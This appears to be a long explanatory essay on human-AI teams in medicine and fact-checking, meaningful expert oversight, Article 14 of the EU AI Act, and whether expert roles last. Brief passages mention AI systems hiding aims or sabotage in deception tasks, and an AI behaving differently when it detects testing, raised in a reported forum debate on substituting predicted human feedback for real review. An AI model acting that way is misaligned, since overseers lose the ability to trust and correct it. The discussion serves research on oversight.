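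Liu and colleagues looked for complementarity in 52 clinical studies. According to the abstract of *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, which the health forum HIFA reproduces, AI can improve clinicians' performance, but teams rarely achieve full complementarity. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. One would expect this if most of the benefit came from following a more accurate model, since senior clinicians presumably have more knowledge of their own to contribute.

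Liu and colleagues also found larger benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made a judgment first. Methods that adjust a model to the confidence an expert states beforehand require that first judgment, so they may lose some of this benefit. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial of a customized GPT, found no clear difference between seeing the AI's opinion first and seeing it second. Clinicians who saw it first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than clinicians with conventional resources, and those who saw it second scored 6.8 points higher. The gap between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance.

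### Why a better model did not help radiologists

Reviews can show how often teams fail but rarely why. The most informative experiment on why they fail is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. They stated the probability of each condition and recommended whether to follow it up. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also had an AI model's probabilities, the patient's history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. The model had learned from X-rays alone, so the history was side information. Five experienced chest radiologists, who had both the X-ray and the history, supplied the reference answers.

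The model's c statistic was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical rule that combined a radiologist's reading with the model's would have reached 0.88, so there was something to gain. When radiologists saw the model's probabilities, they moved toward them, which reduced the average gap by 18%. Yet their average error, the distance between their stated probability and the reference answer, did not fall. The patient's history lowered it by 4%. (Part of that improvement may reflect agreement with the habits of the reference radiologists, who had read the same history.)

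To find out what went wrong, the researchers described how a radiologist updates her estimate:

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{with model}}) = b \,\ln\frac{P(s \mid \text{ill})}{P(s \mid \text{healthy})} + d\,\text{logit}(p_{\text{alone}})$$

Here $s$ is the model's number, and the fraction is how much more common that number is among ill patients than among healthy ones. An ideal reasoner would set $b$ and $d$ to 1 and calculate the fraction only among patients for whom her own evidence is the same. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the model's evidence and 0.88 for their own, and the equation fitted their behavior best when the fraction was calculated among all patients. They therefore gave the model too little weight and treated its number as an independent opinion, although it came from the film they had just read.

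Giving the model too little weight does no harm by itself, because the radiologist still moves her estimate in the right direction, though not far enough. Treating the model's number as independent of her own estimate can move her in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates 20%, and the model gives 40%. Taken alone, the 40% is evidence of disease, since it raises the odds sixfold from the base rate. With the weights above, she would move from 20% to 32%. But her 20% already accounts for the shadow. If the model usually gives more than 40% to patients with a shadow like this one, its 40% is weak evidence against disease, and she should have gone below 20%.

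The researchers estimated what the model's number really added to each reading and compared this with what the number implied if taken alone.

| The model's number, taken alone | Share of readings | Change in average error when radiologists saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and is not overstated | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Points the right way but is overstated | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Points the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

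The model helped when it gave a condition a probability near zero and did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. These effects almost cancel when weighted by how often each occurs, so the model had no effect on average.

Recalibrating the radiologists would not have solved the problem. The researchers found the same pattern after converting each radiologist's stated probabilities into observed frequencies. A calibrated radiologist can still count shared evidence twice, as the Bayesian formula can.

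Experts' calibration about their own accuracy may matter more. About 48% of the radiologists did improve with the model, and neither their experience nor their accuracy without it reliably predicted which ones. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more. Martin was replicating the experiment by Caplin and colleagues on judging ages from photographs, so their result seems to extend to specialists.

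### Letting a model decide who reads the scan

If radiologists use the model's number badly, a hospital could stop showing it to them and use it to assign cases instead. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of a rule that assigns each case to the model, to a radiologist who sees the model's number, or to one who doesn't. They assumed a reading costs $10 and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

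For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the best rule leaves almost every case to the model if a miss costs less than $100. At higher costs, it sends up to 51% of cases to radiologists, who do better on most of them without seeing the model's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the rule would show them the prediction in every case it sent them. Compared with radiologists working alone, the most accurate version of the rule made errors that cost less and saved about $4.90 of reading time per patient. These figures are calculated, however, and radiologists might read differently if they knew that a rule had already removed the easy cases.

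Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) built a delegation system called CoDoC, which learns from past cases when to rely on a model's reading instead of the clinicians'. In retrospective tests on breast cancer and tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives without missing more disease, although for tuberculosis it did so with only some of the models.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more cautious division of labor in breast screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes it as the first randomized trial to introduce AI into a mammography program. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of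 10. The radiologists also had the software's output when they read, so the trial combined advice on the first reading with delegation of the second.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an interim analysis of 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference just missed statistical significance, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports the later results, in which radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Their reading workload fell by 44%, and false positives did not rise significantly.

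Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumors that had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that many were worth finding early. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, provide another check. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the trial was designed to show that the rate was no worse, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

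These are among the best results for any human-AI team in medicine, and they come from real patients. MASAI shows that radiologists with AI can do better than two radiologists without it. But no group in the trial had the software read mammograms alone, so the trial can't show whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone. It also can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the reading rule.

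### Checking the output of language models

Developers also need people to judge what language models produce, often when another model is better at the task. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear gain from delegation even in such a case. The task was to decide whether sentences from Google's Gemini were factually accurate. The AI rater searched the web, assessed each of 1,918 sentences 50 times and took the majority answer. Its confidence was the share of assessments that agreed with that answer. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters.

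The researchers sent people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. If a rule sends a share $s$ of cases to people, and $h$ and $a$ are the accuracies of people and AI on those cases, the gain over the AI alone is

$$s\,(h - a)$$

Here the gain is $0.146 \times 10.8$, or 1.6 percentage points, which took overall accuracy to 89.3%. It is small because people see few cases, but it was statistically significant. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be slightly smaller. Still, the human-AI team also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds.

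Overall accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the AI showed people its search results and selected quotations without its verdict. Some of the extra two points may have come from practice, because the raters who had this help worked in a later round than the unaided ones. In a final round, delegation to unaided raters reached 90.3%.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried similar methods on 1,586 items from eight sources. The items included science questions, long documents, searches for facts, and conversations or records in which an AI might be deceiving somebody. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and at least three people answered it too. The researchers fitted their delegation rules on 40% of the items and tested them on the other 952.

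| | Correct answers on the test items |
|---|---|
| People (majority vote) | 49.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.9% |
| Best delegation rule | 69.3% |

The rule's advantage was about four items, far too few to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a rule that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have reached only about 78% accuracy.

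The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the items on which the model was least confident. On the 122 such items in the test set, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points where the model was wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. About two thirds of the overall improvement therefore came from items that the model would have got right without human help.

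The participants were laypeople, and a chemist would have had more to add on the chemistry questions. Newer models are far better than GPT-5-mini, so the share of questions like those in the test that laypeople get right and the model gets wrong is probably smaller now.

### What separates the gains from the failures

A human-AI team can outperform a model that is better than the people alone only if the people and the model fail on different cases, the team has some way to tell which cases those are, and the people can use what they know. In tests with disappointing results, at least one of these conditions was usually missing.

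Xu and colleagues found that people and the model made different errors. In one set of conversations, people noticed attempts at social manipulation while the model detected technical threats. In another, people recognized warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model detected sabotage hidden in routine operations. But there was no signal to tell the cases people caught from those the model caught. The model's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong, and on the deception tasks its c statistic was about 0.5, no better than guessing. The researchers had already recalibrated that confidence, but recalibration could not fix this.

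Even when a signal finds the model's errors, handing those items to people helps only if people do better on them than the model. The items on which GPT-5-mini was least confident were hard for everyone, and unaided people did worse on them than the model, so sending all of them to people would have lowered the team's accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, people's accuracy also fell on the AI's low-confidence sentences, but much less than the AI's did, so delegation worked.

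The risk score in breast screening has a related weakness, as it is much better at pointing to cancers that radiologists already find than to those they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined past Norwegian mammograms with the software version that MASAI used. The software gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and to 45.0% of interval cancers, although some interval cancers were probably not yet visible at screening. A newer version raised the share to 93.5% for cancers found at screening but barely changed it for interval cancers.

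Whether people can use what they know depends partly on what the software shows them. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller questions and passed those it was unsure about to the participants. This helped them with long documents and searches for facts, but not with deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be hiding its aims, the model produced questions about gardening. None of them was about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, the one question on which the participants' judgment could have helped.

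Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of assistance on the 280 hard sentences. When the AI had judged a sentence correctly, raters were right 71.3% of the time without help and about 85% of the time when they saw its full reasoning and verdict. But seeing the reasoning and verdict made raters significantly less accurate on sentences the AI had judged wrongly. Quotations and search results alone raised accuracy to 79.3% where the AI was right and did no harm where it was wrong, probably because raters still had to reach their own conclusion.

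Even this kind of help stopped working as people improved. Individual unaided raters were right on 75.1% of all the sentences in the first round and 82.7% in the final round. By then, the quotations made no detectable difference on the hard sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy on them. A display that suits novices can therefore make the same people less accurate once they have practiced, and a developer who tests it only at the start would not notice.

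## When the expert's role is more than a formality

In their fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues could say exactly what the human raters contributed because they knew how often a rater's answer replaced the AI's and how often the replacement was right. A hospital that has a doctor confirm each of a model's recommendations may have no such figures, and the doctor's signature doesn't show whether she thought about the case or clicked through it.

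### Four conditions

An expert's role is more than a formality if it meets four conditions, each of which an organization can check.

1. Her input changes some decisions. The organization can count how often the final decision differs from what the model alone would have produced.
2. The changes are improvements on balance. Checking this takes outcomes, or some other reliable standard, for the decisions she changed.
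3. Her input rests on information or authority that the system lacks. An audit like the one of emergency doctors can detect extra information. Authority might be a legal duty to decide, or a patient's trust that lets a doctor settle a treatment with them.
4. She has the time and the means to disagree. Records can show how long she spends on a case and what happens after she objects.

Adam Hart, the nurse in Henderson, met the third condition but hardly the fourth. He had good grounds to disagree with the sepsis alert, but his objection counted only because a doctor happened to overhear it.

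The number of decisions an expert changes doesn't reliably show whether she is paying attention. If she changes none, she may be inattentive, or the model may have made no mistakes she could have caught. To find out which, the organization can mix some old cases with deliberately wrong recommendations into her work and count how many she catches.

### Three experts and one model

Suppose a model decides which of 10,000 patients a year to treat, and 85% of its decisions are right. Three hospitals use it, each with a different kind of expert.

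At one hospital, the expert reads every recommendation and approves them all, including the planted errors. Accuracy stays at 85%.

At another hospital, the expert diagnoses 200 randomly chosen patients a year, and the hospital uses her labels to recalibrate the model. The model gives 2,000 of the 10,000 patients a 40% chance of illness, and the hospital treats only patients above 50%. Forty of the expert's 200 patients come from this group, and 24 of them are ill. The hospital raises the group's probability to 60% and treats all such patients the following year. If 60% of the group is in fact ill, 1,200 of the 2,000 treatment decisions are now right, up from 800.

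At the last hospital, the expert reviews every case and reverses 2,000 decisions, 700 correctly and 1,300 incorrectly.

| Expert | Decisions changed | Changes that were right | Accuracy afterward | Can she disagree about one patient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | – | 85% | Yes, but she never does |
| Labels 200 cases | 2,000 | 60% | 89% | No |
| Overrides often and badly | 2,000 | 35% | 79% | Yes |

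For yes-or-no decisions, if an expert's input reverses a share $s$ of the decisions and a share $r$ of the reversals are right, accuracy changes by

$$s\,(2r - 1)$$

So reversals raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Of the three experts, the one who overrides often has the most visible influence, but the patients would be better off without her overrides. Most of the bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues had the same problem. This expert may still know something useful, and a regression like the one Alur and colleagues used might identify a group of patients for whom her objections are usually right.

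Whether her record is good also depends on how bad each kind of error is, so a hospital has to decide that before it can judge its experts. Suppose, as in the earlier surgery example, that treatment is worthwhile whenever the chance of illness is above 10%. If all her reversals switched patients from no treatment to treatment, a record of 35% would be good.

The expert who labels cases does the most good, but she depends on a small sample. If 60% of the group are ill, there is about a 7% chance that fewer than half of her 40 patients would be, and the hospital would then leave the whole group untreated. She also can't disagree about any particular patient. Whether her role is meaningful depends on whether control over a rule counts as control over decisions.

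### Who is in whose loop

Natarajan and colleagues classify systems by who makes the decision. Their example of a human-in-the-loop system is a video platform where people may flag unsuitable content, but the software weighs their flags and chooses what to show. They call a system AI-in-the-loop when a person makes the decision, such as a doctor who prescribes steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury. Software may warn her about the diabetes, but she decides whether to change the prescription, and she would be treating the patient even without the software.

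A person can check a system's output without being in charge of the decision. Natarajan and colleagues class fraud detection as automation even though people confirm the alerts, and investment advice as collaboration because an adviser chooses the strategy. The classification depends on who is really in control, which an organization chart may not show. It also affects what to measure. Accuracy may be a fair test of a system that decides by itself, but evaluating a system that assists a doctor requires comparing patients' health with and without it.

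Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the loop metaphor itself in *Humanwashing*, a title they coined by analogy with greenwashing for language that uses the presence of a human to make a system sound safe. The metaphor fits a remotely operated robot, whose sensors send information to an operator and whose motors receive instructions back. Decisions about loans or patients usually have no such return path, so a person "in the loop" may, like a colleague copied into an email, be informed but not expected to act.

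Wilson and colleagues accept that a real loop exists when people correct a model and it learns from the corrections. But they argue that learning loops are not designed to provide oversight, and that such systems are nowhere near ready for consequential decisions. They suggest that when somebody mentions a human in the loop, we ask whether the human acts during training or during decisions, what effect this has, and what evidence there is for it.

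This is a serious objection to calibration feedback as a way of keeping experts involved, since labeling cases is such a learning loop. The best reply is that correcting a system's errors in aggregate is a form of control. The expert who labeled 200 cases changed the treatment of 2,000 patients. At five minutes a case, the labeling took her about 17 hours, while reviewing every patient would have taken 833. Her labels also supply the return path that Wilson and colleagues find missing, because she sees a sample of the model's decisions and her diagnoses change its next ones.

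She could also detect a failure by labeling four cases a week instead of 200 at once. Suppose the model's accuracy suddenly drops from 85% to 60%. Ten weeks later, she has 40 new labels. She would have expected the model to be right in about 34 of these cases but finds it was right in about 24, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The model will have made about 1,900 decisions by then, so this method is slow, but it doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance.

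The reply works only if the expert's labels are binding. If the vendor can ignore them, she is just supplying data. Even binding labels don't help a patient whom the model wrongly leaves untreated in March if the correction comes in December. Wilson and colleagues are right that she is not overseeing decisions as they happen. That would require an expert to review individual cases. Experts have done this badly in experiments, which gives the reply some support.

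### Do experts notice a failing system?

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 people classify heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The study calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Participants were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy was 90% in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Every block used the same ten recordings in a different order. In the last block, the picture of each sound came from a different recording, as a further hint that something was wrong.

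The participants' accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone. After that they did better than the AI, so they must have rejected some of its bad advice, but they still did worse than people working without it. After the experiment, 6 of the 48 participants reported that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly whether it had changed. The AI answered every yes-or-no question in the last block wrong, so anyone who noticed could have avoided all mistakes there by giving the opposite answer each time.

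Half the participants had to classify each recording themselves before they saw the AI's answer. This didn't help, although designers often recommend it to keep people thinking for themselves. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the others. The accuracy of their first judgments had stayed about the same throughout, so they were giving up better answers of their own.

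Their confidence in those first judgments did fall, even though the judgments were no less accurate. This is a problem for methods that correct a model separately for each level of the expert's confidence. These methods rely on "fairly sure" meaning the same thing now as when the data was collected, and working with a failing AI seems to change what it means.

The decline was much steeper than it would be in most real malfunctions, and the participants had no patient to examine. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to detect such problems, using tools that monitor many cases at once. This supports making corrections based on many cases together.

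A system can mislead people without deteriorating. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, with little difference between the groups.

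Three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three cases was about 28 points. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show that flawed advice is worse than none. Some of the gap may exist because good advice helped the comparison group.

Case-by-case information about the AI's accuracy can recover some of this loss. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, half of them flawed. Some of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating with a traffic light, supplied by three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true gain could be from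 1.4 to 13.9 points.

More experienced doctors resist bad advice better. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

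### Learning from outcomes that contradict the AI

Perhaps the doctors in these studies would have done better if they had seen how the patients fared. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labeled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless because recovery rates were the same for both groups.

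| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| Treated, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "less sensitive" | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

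In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a useful drug from many patients because of a false label. In the second, they thought a useless drug worked, and worked better for patients with the favorable label.

Some of this is excusable. By following the labels, the physicians lost much of the evidence against them. In the first experiment, the average participant left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what would have happened without the drug. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deferring to the AI may be reasonable when the disease is unfamiliar and the system has presumably passed its tests. (They recruited the participants online and relied on them to report their profession honestly.)

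The ratings of the useless drug are harder to excuse. The average participant treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and about 70% of each group recovered, which is enough evidence to rule out an effect as large as the ratings imply. The high ratings are close to the recovery rate among treated patients, so many physicians may have looked only at those patients without comparing them with the rest.

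A table with the four recovery rates would have made the mistake obvious. Summary feedback has the same advantage over single outcomes when people learn to state probabilities. In a real hospital, though, such a table could mislead, because doctors don't decide at random whom to treat. If they gave the drug mainly to sicker patients, even a good drug might look useless.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

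European law is about to require effective human oversight of many AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the relevant provision of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

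- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

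None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the part of the Act that contains Article 14. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, that part will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A provider that meets such a standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

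Calibration feedback could help meet several of these requirements. A regular sample of expert labels shows what the system can do and whether it is getting worse. Recalibration makes its probabilities easier to interpret, and a record of when an expert followed bad advice might teach her more about automation bias than a general warning. But an expert who only labels a sample can't override a particular output or stop the system, so calibration feedback alone would probably not satisfy Article 14. The words "appropriate and proportionate" leave some room for argument, but it's hard to see how they could remove the power to override altogether. Labelling fits more naturally with the Act's separate requirements on accuracy and risk management, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists among the safeguards that oversight is meant to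 supplement.

The opposite problem is that a system might satisfy the wording of Article 14 without much benefit to anyone. The physicians in the Pakistani trial could ignore ChatGPT, and after 20 hours of training they presumably knew that it could be wrong. They still did worse with flawed advice than their colleagues did with sound advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. A regulator could ask for more direct evidence, such as how many planted errors the overseers catch in the time they normally have.

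### Who answers for the decision

Ben Green criticized oversight rules more broadly in a 2022 paper on government algorithms, which Wilson and colleagues quote at length. Green argues that these rules rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the rules do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the human who checks it, and escape responsibility for the results. Wilson and colleagues add that some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so an organization may gain legally from having a human in the process, whatever that human does.

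The experiments give Green's argument a good deal of support, but they don't show that oversight must fail. People in the heart-sound study rejected some of the bad advice, and the traffic lights helped physicians reject more of it. Green's argument implies that before an agency relies on overseers as a safeguard, it should have to show that they catch errors.

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two American physicians, give reasons for keeping clinicians involved other than catching the AI's errors. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarizes their commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI already matches or exceeds doctors at some diagnostic tasks and expect it to improve. But choosing a treatment also means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and that choice has no single correct answer.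 Patients often differ from the people in clinical trials in their other illnesses, their circumstances or what they want from treatment. A good doctor will therefore sometimes depart from the technically correct answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation." Parsons and Rodman think that a clinician who is accountable for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that bears no consequences.

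The point about patients' goals is persuasive, but it doesn't by itself require a doctor. Patients could tell a model what they want, or make the choice themselves once they know the probabilities. The argument therefore depends heavily on accountability, which may not improve decisions. Bail judges facing re-election changed how often they followed recommendations to detain, but this had little effect on misconduct. Still, a patient may reasonably want someone who can explain the choice and bear some of the consequences if it goes wrong, even if a model would have chosen equally well.

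Parsons and Rodman add that a clinician really owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. This condition guards against the abuse Green describes. A doctor who must sign off 200 recommendations an hour has 18 seconds for each, and a hospital that held her responsible for the mistakes would only be using her to protect itself. With enough time, she can make good use of a well-calibrated probability, because she and the patient need to know how likely an illness is before they can decide which risks to take. Someone other than an expert who only labels cases for recalibration has to answer to the patient, since that expert can be held responsible only for her labels.

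## Whether the role can last

The expert who diagnoses 200 randomly chosen patients a year leaves her hospital 200 worked examples. After ten years there are 2,000, each with the model's input, her diagnosis and often what happened to the patient. A developer could train the next model on these records, and that model might not need her. The argument that calibration feedback ends the role it supports has three premises:

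1. The hospital records each correction with its case and its outcome.
2. With enough records, a model predicts the outcome, or the expert's judgment, as well as the expert does.
3. An expert whose judgment a model can predict adds nothing.

If all of this is true, every useful correction brings the expert closer to being unnecessary.

### What the records leave out

A record usually contains less than the expert knew. In the earlier example of patients with identical inputs, 40% had an informative history that only the doctor heard. She was right for 95% of those patients, while the model was right for 80% of all the patients. Suppose the hospital stores her diagnoses and the outcomes but not the histories. Because the inputs are identical, even a million such records would show only how common the disease is in this group and how often she is right. The model would stay at 80%, and the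 team could still reach 86% only with her help.

Suppose the hospital records every consultation, and a new model learns to interpret the histories as well as she does. The model would then be right for 95% of the patients with an informative history and 80% of the others, giving the same 86% overall accuracy without her. Side information keeps an expert useful only until someone records it, and feedback gives people a reason to record it. Melissa Beebe's objection to the sepsis alert could lead her hospital to add leukemia to the model's inputs, and then nobody would need to raise it for the next patient.

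Somebody still has to examine patients and talk to them, because some information is hard to record. A camera can't detect whether an abdomen is tender, and patients may tell a doctor they trust things they wouldn't say into a microphone. But if a model interprets this information, the doctor's role shrinks to collecting it, which may not require a doctor.

Many corrections also can't be checked against an outcome. No later event will show whether a summary of a court case was good enough, so a model can only learn to imitate the lawyers who judged it, including their shared mistakes. It may still do better than any one of them, because it can avoid their individual mistakes. If an expert interprets a certain pattern correctly nine times out of ten, a model that always gives her usual answer is right every time.

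### How a delegation rule can absorb the expert

A hospital that uses a rule to delegate cases to either an expert or a model can end up copying the expert without meaning to. The best rule has to separate the cases where she is more accurate from those where the model is. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that as she makes finer distinctions, the rule must make finer ones too. Eventually the rule may capture so much of her knowledge that the hospital no longer needs her.

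Suppose a model gives every patient with a rash a 60% chance of having some disease, and so calls them all ill. Half the rashes are blotchy and half are ring-shaped. The disease is present in 90% of patients with blotchy rashes and 30% of those with ring-shaped ones. A doctor who can tell the two apart calls the first group ill and the second healthy. She is right for 90% of the blotchy group and 70% of the ring-shaped group, while the model is right for 90% and 30%. To waste none of her time, the software would send her only the ring-shaped rashes. But if it can recognize those rashes, it can also use past outcomes to find that 70% of these patients are healthy, and so give the doctor's answer without asking her.

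The hospital could instead send her everyone with a rash. Accuracy would still be 80%, and the rule would only have to detect a rash, not tell the two kinds apart. But she would see twice as many patients. The rule learns what she knows because the hospital is trying to save her time.

All this assumes that the rule has the same information as the expert. If she tells the rashes apart by asking where the patient has traveled, a rule without that information can't pick out the patients she should see. This is a weakness of delegation, but it also means the expert is still needed.

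### When conditions change

Records go out of date when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner or a new virus arrives. If conditions change faster than records accumulate, the hospital never has enough current ones, and it will always need an expert to label a few cases every week.

Fresh expert labels are valuable mainly when outcomes are slow to arrive, because a model can learn from fast outcomes directly. If blood cultures come back within days, a developer can update a sepsis model for this winter's patients without asking a doctor to label any of them. But suppose a hospital wants to predict whether a cancer will return within five years, and the standard treatment changes every two. By the time the outcomes of one treatment are known, the hospital has replaced it twice. Specialists can estimate a new drug's effect right away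 from what they know about how it works, but nobody will find out for years how good their estimates were.

The experts' role is more secure when their judgment is itself the standard. If lawyers come to expect more from a summary of a court case, this won't show up in old data, so somebody has to ask them.

### The committee that need not meet

An expert might still add something even if a model could predict her perfectly. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from the fact-checking study, discussed a version of this question in a December 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. They argued that people will probably always have to help confirm that AI systems act in accordance with human values. On questions about those values, they wrote, people are by definition more accurate than any AI.

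Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the post, thought this worked only for easy questions. People give different answers in different contexts, and sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection. Steiner also expected AI to become good enough to predict how people would behave in situations they had never faced.

Bridgers, replying for the group, conceded that "accurate" was a misleading word. People can be wrong about what their values imply, especially when they are rushed. But if nobody would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions, the action is not in line with human values. In that sense people are "definitionally the source of information about human values." She suggested that trained people could deliberate over a series of questions, and an AI would use their deliberations to draft principles for itself. They would then criticize the draft, and the AI could point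 out where their criticisms contradicted their earlier statements.

Steiner agreed that people are the source but denied that an AI would have to consult them each time. A committee that reviews an AI's proposals is a physical system, and a good enough AI could predict what it would say. The AI could then use that prediction as its feedback instead of convening the committee. Steiner thought this might even be safer, because an AI has more ways to manipulate real people than to manipulate a prediction built into its own reasoning.

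In her last reply, Bridgers asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate. The group granted that if an evaluation involving people showed the predictions to be accurate, people could be less involved afterward. It still expected some checking to continue, because values change and because an AI that can tell when it is being tested might behave differently in actual use. Bridgers also pointed out that the group was mainly defending a human role in training, evaluation and monitoring, not in every decision an AI makes.

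She seems to be right that nobody can check the predictions without asking people again. Past verdicts only show how well the AI predicts answers to past questions, and a second AI that agrees with the first may share its mistakes. But the committee doesn't have to meet about everything. If it considers 300 randomly chosen proposals and the AI has predicted every verdict, one can be 95% confident that the AI is wrong about no more than 1% of such proposals. (The AI has to commit to its predictions before it learns which proposals the committee will consider.)

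Random checks are much less useful for detecting rare mistakes. To show in the same way that the AI is wrong about no more than one proposal in 10,000, the committee would have to consider about 30,000 proposals and find that the AI had predicted every decision correctly. If one wrong prediction about a type of proposal could be disastrous, it would be safer for the committee to consider every proposal of that type, even though its decisions would nearly always match the AI's predictions.

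A predictable committee adds little to most decisions, but its occasional meetings show whether the predictions are still good. Much the same is true of the expert who labels 200 cases a year. Even if a model can predict nearly all her diagnoses, the hospital still needs some of them to check that it does.

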